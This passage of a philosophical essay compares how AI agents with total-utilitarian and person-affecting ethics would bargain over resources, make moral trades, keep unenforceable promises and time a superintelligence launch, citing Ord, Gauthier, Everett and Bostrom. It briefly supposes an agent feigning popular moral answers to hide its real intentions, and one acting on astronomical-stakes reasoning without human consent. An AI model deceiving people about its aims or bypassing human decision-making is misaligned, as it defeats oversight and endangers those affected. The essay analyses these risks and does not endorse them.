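The total utilitarian would also prefer some deals to war. Suppose its rival also values resources in proportion to their amount, both believe the agent has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would use up 5% of the galaxy from each side's expected share. The agent can then expect 55% from a fight and the rival 35%, so both would prefer any split that gives the agent between 55% and 65%. But if each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each wants at least 55%, and no split satisfies both. An agent that would settle for 1% could still reach a deal despite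 much larger errors of this kind.

However, the easily satisfied agent's rival has no reason to offer it more than 1%, and may take even that back once it controls the other 99%. The easily satisfied agent should therefore worry less about the size of its share than about how to keep it.

Caring only about existing beings also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be easy to satisfy. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) notes that extra wealth today adds little to people's well-being once they have met their basic needs. But he thinks advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of subjective life, and it isn't clear that the value of having more of these would fall off sharply. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) notes that someone could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. A presentist that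 added up years of bliss for the ten beings in the earlier example might fight for a galaxy as readily as a total utilitarian.

An agent is easy to bargain with if extra resources soon become nearly worthless to it. This is more likely if it cares about a fixed number of beings, because a total utilitarian can always use more resources to create more beings. But an impersonal agent might also settle for a modest share if it thought there was a limit to how good the universe could be.

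### Moral trade

Agents with different ethics can sometimes both get more of what they value by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

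Trade can work even between people who want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which fights poverty. Two agents preparing for war over a galaxy are in a similar position, because much of each agent's spending on weapons only cancels out the other's.

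Ord suggests a lottery or a side payment when the parties can't divide something. In the bargaining example, a total utilitarian would be as happy with a 50% chance of a galaxy as with half of it, whereas the agent that needs only 1% would give up nearly everything to avoid a coin toss that might leave it with nothing. The total utilitarian could therefore take on the risk in return for most of the resources.

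Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this idea to the distant future. Suppose most people want a society that is good by common-sense standards and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could fill every other reachable galaxy with as much well-being as possible. Each group would get almost the best future it could imagine. A strict presentist should be an ideal partner in such a deal, since it has no use for distant galaxies beyond what existing beings need and doesn't mind who comes to live there.

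The deal is much harder if both sides want every galaxy. The Forethought essay warns that people might collect galaxies for their own sake, or fill them with shrines to themselves. People also don't reliably run out of things to want when they become very rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, though their wealth could earn them about $800 billion a year. Two groups could still gain by using the same resources for something they both value. For example, if one wants beings to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise, they could create beings who are both.

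Threats could destroy the gains from these deals, and would affect agents differently. A rival could threaten to create a billion miserable minds unless a total utilitarian handed over its galaxies. The same threat would not move a strict presentist, because those minds don't exist yet. Both are vulnerable to threats against existing beings. An extortionist therefore has more ways to threaten an impersonal agent, unless that agent can commit never to give in.

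Ord observes that people rarely trade on moral differences, but constantly trade on differences in taste. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with supporters of other candidates in other states. In 2012, the founders of the website Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the matched money to charity, but they took the site down before any trades occurred, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. These examples show that moral trade can attract people, but they aren't evidence that rivals would divide the universe peacefully.

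### Promises when nobody can enforce them

Moral trades depend heavily on trust. Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, and she also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord suggests partial remedies, such as regular checks or a deposit that either party loses by cheating. He thinks trust could be particularly difficult for consequentialists. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation, then under most forms of consequentialism they should break it whenever the money or effort would do more good elsewhere. Someone with a firm rule against breaking promises has an advantage, because others can rely on the rule.

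The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even a self-interested agent gains by being disposed to keep agreements with others who keep theirs. He called such an agent a constrained maximiser, and contrasted it with a straightforward maximiser, which breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. His argument requires agents to judge how others are disposed to act more accurately than chance, but not perfectly.

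Suppose two agents get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they don't. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves its victim with 0. A fraction k of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a cheat fools a constrained maximiser with probability q. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1 + kp − (1 − k)q, and a cheat can expect 1 + 2kq. Keeping agreements is the better disposition when

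p/q > (1 + k)/k.

Agents that keep agreements must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as likely if they make up only a tenth. Gauthier's conclusion is therefore plausible for agents that can inspect each other closely, perhaps by examining each other's code, but not for a lone honest agent among strangers whose intentions it can't detect.

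A total utilitarian could accept Gauthier's reasoning and make itself an agent that keeps promises, because it could then make more deals. It would have to keep its word even when breaking it would do more good, so it would no longer choose every act by its results. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would be another solution because agents could cooperate without trusting each other's ethics.

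A presentist that maximises the welfare of everyone alive has the same reason to break promises as a utilitarian. Its concerns also change whenever someone is born, so a partner should be wary of a long agreement with it unless it can bind itself.

Gauthier's argument justifies protecting only those who can offer something in a bargain. He accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. His argument, like the evolution of reciprocity, does not explain concern for the powerless, which must have another source.

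### Whom people trust

If people could choose which agents to deal with, they might avoid those who reason like utilitarians. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this in five studies. Participants learned how other people had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. They rated people who refused to push him as more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as social partners. They also trusted them with more money in economic games where a partner could keep what participants handed over.

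These studies are only about willingness to harm. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) separated willingness to harm from impartial helping, using dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Some were about harming a few people to help many, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients at the expense of older ones. Others were about whether a country should keep medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good.

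In one part of the study, 17,591 participants said how much they trusted leaders who took each position. In another, 12,638 voted for a leader to handle a charitable donation, some of which the leader could secretly keep. On both measures, participants put less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save others, but more in leaders who endorsed helping everyone impartially.

An agent that wants people's trust should therefore help strangers and refuse to sacrifice anyone. Most language models endorsed roughly this combination when researchers gave them a questionnaire on utilitarianism. Either a total utilitarian or a person-affecting agent could fit it by accepting a ban on killing. Neither study asked about possible beings, so the results don't show whether people would trust an agent less for wanting to create as many happy beings as it could.

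The results also concern how trustworthy people seem, not how they behave. An agent that understood these results could give the popular answers and hide its real intentions.

### When only existing beings count

Agents that count only existing beings can be dangerous to those who come later. Suppose the ten have enough resources to support 100 generations of ten beings, each at a welfare of 50. If they use up all the resources now, each of the ten has a welfare of 51 instead. A presentist agent would choose this, since the ten gain 10 in total and nobody else counts. The choice prevents the existence of 99 later generations, which would have had a total welfare of 49,500.

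A necessitarian would probably do the same, because using up the store determines whether those generations exist. Even if people would be born either way, a choice this large would usually change which people they were, as in the non-identity problem. An agent that accepts the procreation asymmetry would refuse to leave miserable descendants, but it could still use up the store and leave no descendants.

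In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom tries to show how much an impersonal agent would think is at stake in delaying space colonisation. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimates that machines built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human lives per century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count and 10 billion can live around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

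Despite this seemingly overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

For a person-affecting agent, extinction at the time Bostrom wrote would have meant the loss of about 40 years of life on average for each of six billion people. He thought that would be a huge disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If living people have some chance of surviving long enough to enjoy the resources of space, they have much more to lose, but they also need the technology to arrive before they die. According to Bostrom, a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, whereas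 a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age.

Narveson would reply that the lost lives are no loss to anyone. A more practical worry is that such enormous numbers could justify almost any sacrifice of people alive now. In a later paper, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom recalls writing in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians treating this claim "as a guide to policy worth taking literally". The worry applies even more to an agent that could act on Bostrom's claim without persuading any politicians.

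### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) considers the problem from a person-affecting view. He asks how much extinction risk existing people should accept to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough.

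In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and didn't improve them, the limit would be 33%.

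The model becomes more cautious when people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it would reach about 19% after 9.4 years. After that, existing people would lose more through ordinary deaths in another year of waiting than they would gain in safety.

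A total utilitarian could use a similar calculation, but the danger it worries about while waiting is that humanity goes extinct for some other reason. If that risk is h per year and the value of the present generation's lives is negligible beside that of the long future, the agent should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and the same safety progress, the two agents choose very differently:

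| | Wait | Risk of extinction at launch | Share of people alive now who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| Total utilitarian | 38 years | 0.9% | 61% |

The presentist accepts about twenty times as much risk to all future generations as the total utilitarian, who lets far more existing people die. The second row is only an illustration, because nobody knows the value of h. If h were 0.5%, the total utilitarian would launch at a risk of about 4.5%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than that.

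In Bostrom's more detailed models, a modest delay is usually best. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a nearly finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly towards that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. He stresses that he is not recommending a policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

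Haggstrom is unconvinced by this disclaimer. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom believes a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

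The objection about consent shows that the model's recklessness isn't only due to its neglect of future people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of extinction could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader noticed that launching would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. A presentist that accepted a ban on killing would refuse to launch.

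In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related criticism that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they have such preferences. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view. He added that his earlier papers had examined the impersonal stance by itself, and that governments follow that stance even less.

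How much existing people care about later generations therefore matters to anyone who might live under a person-affecting agent. One participant thought that most people care mainly about themselves and their living family and friends, and cited falling birth rates. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend much less on these problems than on present comforts. Surveys by Coleman and colleagues give some support to both sides, since respondents tended to think extinction bad but to prioritize more immediate problems. An agent that served all the wishes of existing people would give the future some protection, but probably much less than a total utilitarian would.

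Other critics said Bostrom's model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. This is a serious omission even on a person-affecting view, because the victims would be people alive today. If people lived for 1,400 years, a small chance of permanent servitude could outweigh a much larger chance of a good life.

Some commenters wanted to put the effort into cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or into medicine that slows ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make it better for existing people to wait longer for superintelligence. This gives the two kinds of agent something to trade. Suppose the total utilitarian pays for medicine that immediately raises everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200. By Bostrom's formula, the presentist would then wait about 24 years instead of 9.4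 and launch at a risk of about 4% instead of 19%. About 11% of the people alive now would die during the longer wait, roughly half as many as during the shorter one without the medicine.
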